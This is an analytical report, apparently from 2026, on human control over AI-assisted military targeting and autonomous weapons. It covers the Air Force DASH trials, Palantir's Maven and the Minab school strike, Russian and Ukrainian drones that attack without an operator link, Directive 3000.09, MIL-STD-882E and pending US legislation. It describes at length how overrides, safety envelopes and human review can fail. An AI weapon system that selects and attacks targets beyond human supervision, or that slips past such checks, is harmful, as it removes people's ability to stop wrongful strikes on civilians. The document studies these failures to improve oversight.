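DASH 2 gives reason to expect that operators would have difficulty catching errors. The options included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that battle managers like him would need more training to make full use of them. He also valued the tools for suggesting options that operators would not have thought of, but operators are least able to check those options.

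Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, then in charge of the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favoured narrow uses of AI in which people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Ranking weapons for one target fits that description better than producing a plan that combines several services.

None of the published accounts describes a test with false tracks, jammed sensors or an enemy that tried to mislead the software. In DASH 3, people and software worked from the same briefing data, so a wrong identification in those data could have misled both, a common-cause failure.

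DASH 1 required the tools' recommendations to respect limits such as the rules of engagement. Each tool therefore had to apply the limits itself, and the accounts mention no separate safety envelope, meaning an independent check that would block recommendations that broke them. MASH's orchestrator would be a convenient place for such a check because every plan passed through it between tools. Henley and DefenseScoop describe the orchestrator only as a way to exchange data.

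### The trial of July 2026

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). A Space Force officer led the crew. Henley's article of the same title reports that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the simulation. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

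Changing the rules partway through a run is a good way to test whether a planner stays within its limits. A tool might keep recommending a shot that the new rules forbid, or a crew might not notice that an earlier plan is no longer allowed. Software recorded how each run progressed, with and without the companies' tools, and showed the results to crews and developers immediately. The published account includes no accuracy figures or information on whether the tools followed the new rules.

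The Air Force wants to move successful tools onto classified networks, where crews could use them with real performance data. Outsiders may then learn less about how well the tools work. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that in August 2026 two members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office and the classification of its formerly public reports.

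## Human control in the wars of 2026

The Air Force tested its planning tools in trials against a simulated enemy. In February 2026, between two of those trials, US commanders began a campaign against Iran using software that did some of the same work. The wars of 2026 show two ways a formal human override can fail in practice. People may have to approve more targets than they can properly check, or a weapon may have no communications link through which anyone could stop it.

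### What Maven did in the campaign against Iran

The Maven Smart System is targeting and command software made by the US company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data feeds, including satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), it classifies targets, recommends weapons and draws up strike packages. The version used against Iran included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, which ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

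Maven used a trained model for only part of a battle manager's job. CSIS describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or direct thousands of drones in real time.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

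The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February, and Central Command said US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It is unclear how many of those targets came from Maven. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* credits the system with more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, while Military Times mentions "hundreds" of strike coordinates.

### One target every 86 seconds

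One thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. The pace later slowed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets after a month, an average of about one every three minutes.

It would be wrong to conclude that someone had 86 seconds to check each target. The figure is the average time between strikes. Many people can review targets at once, and they can review a fixed site such as a naval base long before anyone attacks it. The average time for each target depends on how many teams there are and how long they work:

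| Review teams | Hours each team works before the attack | Average review of each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 12 | 36 minutes |
| 10 | 120 | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 120 | 6 hours |

All four cases are invented, and each is compatible with 1,000 strikes in a day. The public accounts do not give the real number of reviewers or the hours they worked.

The closest thing to a measurement is in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. That figure covers only preparing a list, and staff may have spent much more or much less time checking the targets on it.

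Other evidence also suggests that time was short. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small". Neither the officials nor Feldstein said how many minutes a reviewer had.

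### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reports that two missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. The school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base.

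Satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

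O'Connor lists "ignored warnings" among the causes US officials have given the press. If the analyst's note was one of those warnings, "ignored" may be the wrong word, because the people choosing targets may never have seen it.

Many people could have stopped the strike, since a target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. But extra reviewers help only if they can see something that reveals the mistake. Suppose a fifth of wrong records contain a visible clue, and each reviewer notices a visible clue half the time. Five reviewers would catch 19 percent of the wrong records, and 50 would catch at most 20 percent. If adding a recent satellite image to each file raised the share with a visible clue to four-fifths, the original five would catch about 78 percent. On the Vincennes, too, the extra approvals all depended on one mistaken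 identification.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, whose work includes mapping the civilians and buildings around a target, might have supplied fresh evidence, but none of them reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the specialists in planning. Their review was routine by then but not required, and Bloomberg found it unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

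### Over-reliance on AI and Palantir's denial

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed.

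Both statements can be true, because planning software can work exactly as designed and still process a wrong record. Some people apparently trusted the software to make a check that Palantir says it was not meant to make, which is an unusual form of automation bias. Palantir's denial does not settle whether software this central to targeting should accept a years-old classification without a warning.

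Palantir has since added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features have already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms. Their usefulness depends heavily on which data they can access, since rechecking the same database would probably have found nothing wrong with the Minab record. NDTV reports that targeting experts hope for automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would at least be independent of the military's files.

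A safety envelope could also block a strike on any fixed site that nobody had checked against a new image within, say, the past year. Software can enforce this easily because it needs only the date of the last check. If 300 of 1,000 targets were overdue and each check took half an hour, 50 teams could recheck them all in three hours. The rule would still fail if a hurried reviewer glanced at the image and renewed the old label.

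The evidence for an outdated record is strong, since satellite images and sources for both CNN and Bloomberg support it. The evidence that haste and reliance on AI contributed is weaker, because it comes mainly from unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry, and outsiders cannot read the report to see how much weight it gives each failure. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed people, not AI, for feeding old data to Maven.

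No public evidence shows that Maven misread an image of the school or decided by itself to attack it. Military Times cites Pentagon data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, but that figure matters little to Minab, because the known error there was in a record that people had failed to update. The evidence also does not show whether more time, less AI or a larger civilian-harm team would have saved the school.

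### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened its full investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. By September the main report had been nearly complete for several months, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a plan to withhold it until after the 3 November elections, although the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

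A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon treats the investigation as unfinished.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said US forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. This finding does not settle what part the software played.

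Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without that check, a military cannot tell whether its AI tools make mistakes more or less common.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The New York Times concluded from Ukrainian evidence that the drone had no human pilot, according to a summary in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Its operators had sent it towards the filling station, and onboard software was then supposed to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank.

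Ukrainian investigators found cameras in the drones used against the city but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The investigators also found Jetson Orin modules, small computers made by the US company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software. The data on them was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drones used to stay on course and the code that listed the kinds of objects to attack.

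Some of these clues are weak on their own. A drone can receive orders without transmitting, and both armies also control some drones through a thin optical cable, which needs no radio. Target-recognition software can assist a human pilot instead of replacing one. But together, a missing antenna, stored maps and a list of targets are strong evidence that Russia has built drones to attack without an operator.

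The evidence about the drone that killed the three people is less complete. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack too. The account is probably right, but it depends on Ukrainian investigators' examination of an enemy weapon, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed using autonomous targeting.

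The drone never reached its target, a filling station in a city. According to Tom's Hardware, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The software therefore does not seem to have mistaken the victims for a target. A limit on target types could not have saved them, because such a limit does not control where a drone crashes. An operator with a video link might have steered around the building. But people had chosen the target, and no safeguard on the drone would have corrected that choice.

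### The Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control two years earlier. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", which might suggest that jamming broke the connection and the drones kept operating without a human operator.

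According to other accounts, the drones were designed to operate without a link. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who supplied the technology, as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they searched a set area and attacked what they recognised. Operators could not see any video or intervene.

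This account is much less firm than the one from Zaporizhzhia. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test and that nobody recorded the attacks. Crews who later inspected the area with piloted drones found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". They inferred that the autonomous drones had hit them, but on an active front something else could have done so. RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"* treats the inspection as clear proof, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the deaths unconfirmed. The test plausibly took place, but its results are uncertain.

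Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test. Ukraine's government forbids AI from taking over the final stage of an attack, and an officer from another drone unit told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control. The rule may be loosening in practice. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces had been testing systems in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets, and Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel stores and military equipment.

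### Limits set before launch

Operators need a communications link to override a weapon after launch. Without one, they may know that a bus has driven into the search area or that soldiers have started to surrender, but be unable to change the weapon's orders. The only safeguards left are the limits loaded before launch on what kinds of object the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

A simple estimate shows what those limits can do. Let *r* be the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre in an hour, *A* the search area, *T* the search time in hours and *m* the chance that the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target. If there are enough drones to attack everything they select, the expected number of mistaken attacks is

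*r* × *A* × *T* × *m*

Suppose one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre per hour and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for targets. A ten-minute search of 2 square kilometres would lead to about one mistaken attack in 60 missions, and an hour's search of 10 square kilometres would lead to one in two.

A weapon that searches a smaller area for less time also finds fewer enemy vehicles. If these vehicles arrive at a steady rate too, tight limits on area and time reduce the number of mistakes but not the share of attacks that are mistakes. To reduce that share, planners must pick places with few civilians or require a closer match before the weapon attacks. A trench line that civilians have left is much safer on this measure than a filling station in a city.

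Time is the easiest limit to enforce, because an onboard clock needs no outside signal. A limit on area works only if the drone can determine its position. Jamming can block both satellite navigation and the radio link, so one attack could disable the override and weaken the envelope (a common-cause failure). The Russian drones' stored terrain images let them navigate without satellite signals, but a drone that matches the terrain to the wrong image could leave its permitted area without detecting the error.

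Limits on target type are the hardest to enforce because the drone has to recognize what it sees. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Missing a target is usually safer than attacking the wrong one, provided the drone has instructions for what to do when it finds nothing.

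For the Russian and Ukrainian drones, as for the agents on the X-62A, a safety envelope must include limits outside the trained model. The public accounts of the drones mention no separate check.

### What a weapon can do when it loses contact

Many weapons have a link that may fail during a mission. CSIS says most drones that lose theirs now fall or drift off course. Designers can choose something better in advance, but every option has a cost:

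| Behaviour after losing contact | When it is reasonably safe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and try to reconnect | The interruption is short and the drone has enough power | The enemy shoots it down, or it runs out of power |
| Return to a set point | It can navigate without satellite signals | It brings a live warhead back, or leads the enemy to its crew |
| Disarm and land or crash in a set area | The area is empty and the drone can reach it | Falling wreckage hurts someone, or the enemy recovers the drone |
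| Continue against a target that a person has already approved | The target is fixed and the attack is seconds away | Civilians arrive and nobody can cancel the attack |
| Search for and attack new targets | The limits set before launch are tight and civilians are absent | Every error in those limits or in recognition goes uncorrected |

When a drone loses its link matters as much as what it does next. Meduza reports that the only widespread use of machine vision so far has been to lock on to a target in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen it. If the link fails at that stage, the operator can no longer cancel the attack but has already chosen the target. If the link fails before the operator has chosen, the first three options in the table keep the drone from choosing a target itself.

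Lost contact is more dangerous when a person is on the loop, able to veto attacks but not required to approve them, because the weapon could keep attacking when no veto can reach it. Designers can prevent this by requiring a regular signal to renew the weapon's permission to attack. If the signal stops for a few seconds, the weapon switches to its backup action. But an enemy can then prevent attacks by jamming the signal. If jamming cut off 60 of every 100 drones, only 40 could still attack, and a commander would have a strong reason to send drones that need no link.

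If a battle manager defending the air base loses its link to the launchers while the fast track is approaching, no setting is safe, because the track could still be a cruise missile or the returning jet. Local crews could fall back on an order such as "weapons tight", but they would then depend on their own sensors, as the isolated Patriot batteries did in 2003.

Interceptor drones may ease the problem because they can turn back. RBC-Ukraine describes a planned Ukrainian air-defence system called ALITA, with 64 interceptors that would take off automatically when a threat appeared. An operator would still have to give the final order to ram or explode. Launching early would give the defenders more time without committing them to the attack.

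Two people would run the system. If all 64 interceptors needed approval at once and each decision took six seconds, the operators would need more than three minutes to approve them all. In that time, an interceptor at its top speed of 450 kilometres per hour would cover 24 kilometres. If jamming cut the link before the operators had finished, the interceptors still awaiting approval could turn back without hitting a friendly aircraft, but the attacking drones would keep coming.

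## US rules on human judgment and software safety

US policy sets conditions on how the US military designs, tests and approves weapons that choose and attack targets without an operator, but does not ban them. Russia apparently built its Zaporizhzhia drones to attack in this way. The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A technical standard, MIL-STD-882E, sets how thoroughly engineers must check software that could contribute to an accident.

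On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Five days later a Senate committee finished a bill that would write parts of it into law.

### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats said at the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where forces use the weapon. For example, people can exercise judgment by approving each shot, or by choosing the area, the targets and the time limit before launch.

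The definitions support this reading. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive sets out how to approve such weapons, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every shot. Three senior officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree before fielding. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

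The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. A Defense Department official nevertheless claimed in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". US forces may have operated that way, but they could change the practice without violating the directive.

Many defensive systems do not need the senior review at all. In the air-base example, the categories would work out roughly like this:

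| What the battle manager does | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends shots, and a person selects the targets | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Fires at drones attacking the base unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Fires at those drones with nobody able to stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Attacks targets in enemy territory unless a person stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |

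The exemption in the second row covers defence against sudden or very large attacks on bases and crewed vehicles. It applies only to "materiel" targets (equipment, not people), and the directive does not specify how to treat a crewed aircraft. Patriot's automatic mode in 2003 would probably have qualified for the exemption. A learned planner could therefore control a base's air defences without the review required for a slower, offensive weapon, although the directive's design and testing rules would still apply.

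### Limits on time and area

The directive requires something close to a safety envelope. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Those two backup actions suit a drone searching for vehicles. Without a communications link, the drone cannot request input, so it has to stop. They suit air defence less well, because ending the engagement with the fast track could let a cruise missile through. The directive partly allows for this. It calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it leaves others to define, while still meeting the mission's objectives. It also states that the aim is not to avoid all risk by never firing.

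Software cannot measure a commander's intentions, so someone has to turn them into settings, such as a time limit of 10 minutes and an area of 2 square kilometres. Even correct settings can produce the wrong result, as in the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003. Under the directive, those shots would count as unintended engagements even though the software followed its settings.

### Controls for the operator

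The directive also requires displays and controls to show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A display that met the first requirement might have warned the Patriot tactical director that readying the launchers would fire a missile. With better feedback on status, the Gettysburg's new shift might have known about the fault in its identification equipment.

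Turning a function off may not stop a shot in time. The directive deals with timing mainly in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Under a strict reading, Patriot's 15-second veto might fail this test, because operators could not check a track that quickly.

However, the directive does not require developers to measure how long operators take. In the senior review, officials must confirm that tests have demonstrated the controls and training, but most base defences do not go through that review.

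### Realistic testing

Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The Air Force has not published evidence that its DASH tools were tested this way, and the requirement may not have applied to them because they were advisory tools in an experiment.

The directive defines failure to include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, as well as faulty code. Testing the planner alone would therefore be incomplete. Testers would also need to put operators at the controls, feed them false tracks and jam the link.

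After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened its critical safety features. Substantial changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings can also require a new senior review. This rule is hard to apply to a learned planner, because retraining can change its behaviour without changing its code, and the directive does not specify how much retraining is substantial. If engineers changed a fielded weapon's software as often as the X-62A team did, they would have to retest it constantly.

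### Whether the directive covers battle-management software

The directive applies only to weapon systems. It clearly covers a launcher, but it is less obvious whether it covers a planner running on a distant server. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations would fall. CSIS has proposed stating explicitly that the directive covers software that directs weapons.

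There is a good argument that the directive already covers such software if it can cause a shot by itself. The directive defines an operator as a person. If a planner picks a target and a launcher fires without anyone choosing that target, no operator has selected it, so the planner and launcher together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The exemption for base defence also mentions networked weapons away from the base, which suggests the drafters did not think of a weapon as a single machine.

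The rules are harder to apply to software that only gives advice. A semi-autonomous weapon can use software to identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot. The operator must keep control over the selection, but the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for that decision. An officer who approved a thousand of Maven's recommendations after a glance at each could arguably still count as having selected the targets.

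An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of target. One decision could therefore cover all 40 drones in a raid, but permission to shoot any drone that appeared would make the weapon autonomous. Just Security raises the question of what should happen if an operator selects a formation of tanks and it breaks up before the attacking drones arrive. Air defenders could face the opposite problem if a returning jet flew close to an approved raid and the planner added it to the group.

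### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The directive requires developers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system-safety standard, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers normally grade a hazard by its severity and likelihood. Likelihood is hard to estimate for software because there is seldom a useful record of how often a particular function fails. For software, the standard therefore replaces likelihood with the amount of control the software has over the hazard.

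For hazards that could kill someone, the grades are:

| Software's control over the hazard | Work required |
|---|---|
| 1. It acts, and nothing can reliably detect and stop a mistake in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. It acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. A person or another system must complete its command, and there are several independent safeguards | The same, but without analysis of the code |
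| 4. It provides safety-related information, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. It has no effect on safety | None |

Adding an independent safeguard that has time to act moves software from category 1 to category 2. If the hazard is fatal, this move does not reduce the required safety work. That work falls only if the software's command has no effect until someone or something else completes it. For hazards one step less severe, such as a permanent partial disability, moving to category 2 removes the need to analyze the software's code.

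A battle manager that fires unless a person stops it would be in category 2 if the person had time to act, and in category 1 if not. One that needs approval for each shot could be in category 3 if it also had independent safeguards. An advisory tool could be in category 3 rather than category 4, because the standard puts information used for critical decisions in category 3 when there are redundant safeguards. The standard puts a display in category 2 if an operator must react to it immediately to prevent an accident. The missile label on a Patriot screen in 2003 was much closer to category 2 than to category 4.

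Developers could assign the wrong grade if they treat safeguards as independent when they are not, for example when a safety envelope and an operator both rely on the same track label.

Analysing a learned planner's code reveals little about its behaviour, which comes mostly from training. Developers therefore have a reason to write the safety envelope as a small conventional program and to let the planner's commands take effect only if that program permits them. The planner might then qualify for category 3, but the envelope would need the most thorough checks because it would be the software preventing a fatal mistake.

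If developers used AI to write the envelope, a newer rule would apply. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction does not govern what a planner may decide.

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme can field software without doing the required work. A manager who leaves out the work for the highest grade must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. The protection depends on whether the person asked to accept the risk is willing to refuse.

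### The update ordered in June 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* dates the signing to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September.

There was still no public sign of the new version in early December. The Pentagon may have approved one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. If it has not, the 2023 directive remains in force and the update is three months late.

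The memorandum does not settle whether a person must approve each shot. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition as easily as a human in the loop. The definition also sets no time limit for corrective action.

Another clause affects design more clearly. It aims to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could still build a safety envelope, but could not keep sole control of its limits or its off switch. The military would have to decide who may change them.

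### The April targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future with less human involvement than the directive does, in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, a new chapter says the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This forecast does not permit anyone to field a particular weapon, because the directive governs weapon approval and doctrine only guides how commanders and their staffs work. But a commander who expects software to start attacks may request weapons and train crews accordingly, long before anyone reviews a specific system.

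The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the changes to several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons. It is unclear whether the war with Iran influenced them. This is hard for the public to judge because the latest version available to it dates from 2018.

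If the military moved from having people start attacks to having people monitor them, MIL-STD-882E would normally put the software in a more demanding category, and developers would have to do more safety work.

### The Senate committee's proposed rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its rules in the defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main requirements. Systems would have to:

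- let operators supervise them and intervene in or end their use of force
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It supports wider use of autonomous weapons and keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

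The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The exact wording could matter a great deal. Kelly's version, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, requires supervision, intervention and manual control only "when appropriate given system design", and all its design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable". A developer who built a drone without an antenna could argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design. The Arms Control Association's summary of the committee's text has no such qualifiers, but it may have left them out.

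Manual control is also hard to guarantee. Kelly's bill requires it when an enemy jams or deceives the system, but the jamming may also cut the link a person would need to take over. People also lose skills they do not use, so the bill calls for regular tests of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats by hand. These tests would address Hawley's complaint about Patriot crews more directly than adding another override button.

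The incident records could be the most useful part of Kelly's bill. It would require reports whenever a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Alpha Battery's false missile track in 2003 would have counted. If crews saw 100 false tracks and fired on two, engineers would have 100 cases to study instead of two. The Patriot units in Kuwait might also have received the warning from Jordan through a shared record.

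Under the same bill, the Pentagon's independent testing office would have to certify weapons that can choose and attack targets without human supervision. An independent team would first try to defeat each weapon by jamming, deception and other means, and the weapon would need retesting after a significant software update. A base-defence system with a human on the loop would apparently not need certification, just as it does not need the directive's senior review. The committee's text would also give the testing office a central role, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

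None of this is law yet. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212 in July. That month, a Senate vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed despite a 50–46 majority, because it needed 60 votes. Staff from the two armed services committees have since been negotiating a compromise, and it is unclear whether the autonomy rules will survive.

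Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that lawmakers were still asking for changes to other parts of the bill in early December. If Congress does not finish the bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The new Democratic majority would then start again, probably with Senator Jack Reed as chair of the Senate committee. Reed co-wrote the bill that the committee used for most of its autonomy text, so the rules could well return.

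### Whether to put the limits in law

The main argument for a law is that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, while changing a statute would require a vote in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that the department might adopt new policy too quickly to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried about a new directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thinks Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force.

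A law could also require the Pentagon to publish evidence it has little reason to release voluntarily, such as its findings on the Minab school strike. Kelly's bill would require the testing office to publish standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The DASH results released so far do not measure this joint performance.

The argument against such rules is that they become outdated quickly and that delay can kill people. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI may be outdated within six months. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations for slowing the military's adoption of AI. A base that waits a year for a better battle manager has to use the old one against drone attacks in the meantime.

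Whether a review is worth the delay depends on what it is likely to find. Suppose a new system would save two lives a month and a review would delay it by three months, losing six lives. If the review has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would have killed 40 people, it saves four lives on average, fewer than the six lost to the delay. At 20 percent, it saves eight and is worth doing. Neither side has published figures like these for a real system.

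Some of the delay comes from the approval process rather than testing. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to speed up approval of counter-drone systems. Under the order, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and the services cannot repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials can give limited or temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

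Most of these steps save time without removing a safeguard, which weakens the claim that safety rules must slow fielding. The ban on repeat reviews is the riskiest step for learned planners, because someone has to decide whether retraining counts as a material change. Temporary approval could suit a battle manager well, because a base could use a new planner for advice while testers finish checking whether it can safely fire with a human on the loop.

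## Proposed designs that combine both safeguards

US policy requires people to exercise judgment over the use of force, but it leaves engineers to work out how a person's decision can reach a weapon in time. Burak Oktenli, who studied applied intelligence at Georgetown University, raised this problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point and proposed an independent check on what an autonomous system may do. Two older projects deal with the same problem. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a safety layer for armed robots, with rules for overriding it, and a team at the Naval Postgraduate School listed the ways an automated battle-management aid could fail. The work of all three supplies most of the parts of a combined design, but none of them tested those parts together.

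### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) describe forbidding rules, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligating rules, which come from the orders for a particular mission. The governor permits a shot only if no forbidding rule applies and at least one obligating rule does, so the robot does not attack even a lawful target without orders to do so.

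A person can override the governor to stop a shot or to allow one it has blocked, but the two overrides work differently. A single operator can stop a shot immediately from the console without first reading an explanation. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared this control to a "big red button".

Forcing a shot that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. Each sends a separate coded message, and neither message may come from the robot's own launch platform. The software first displays every rule the shot would break, and the operator must tick off each one. It then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it might be wiser to leave this option out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

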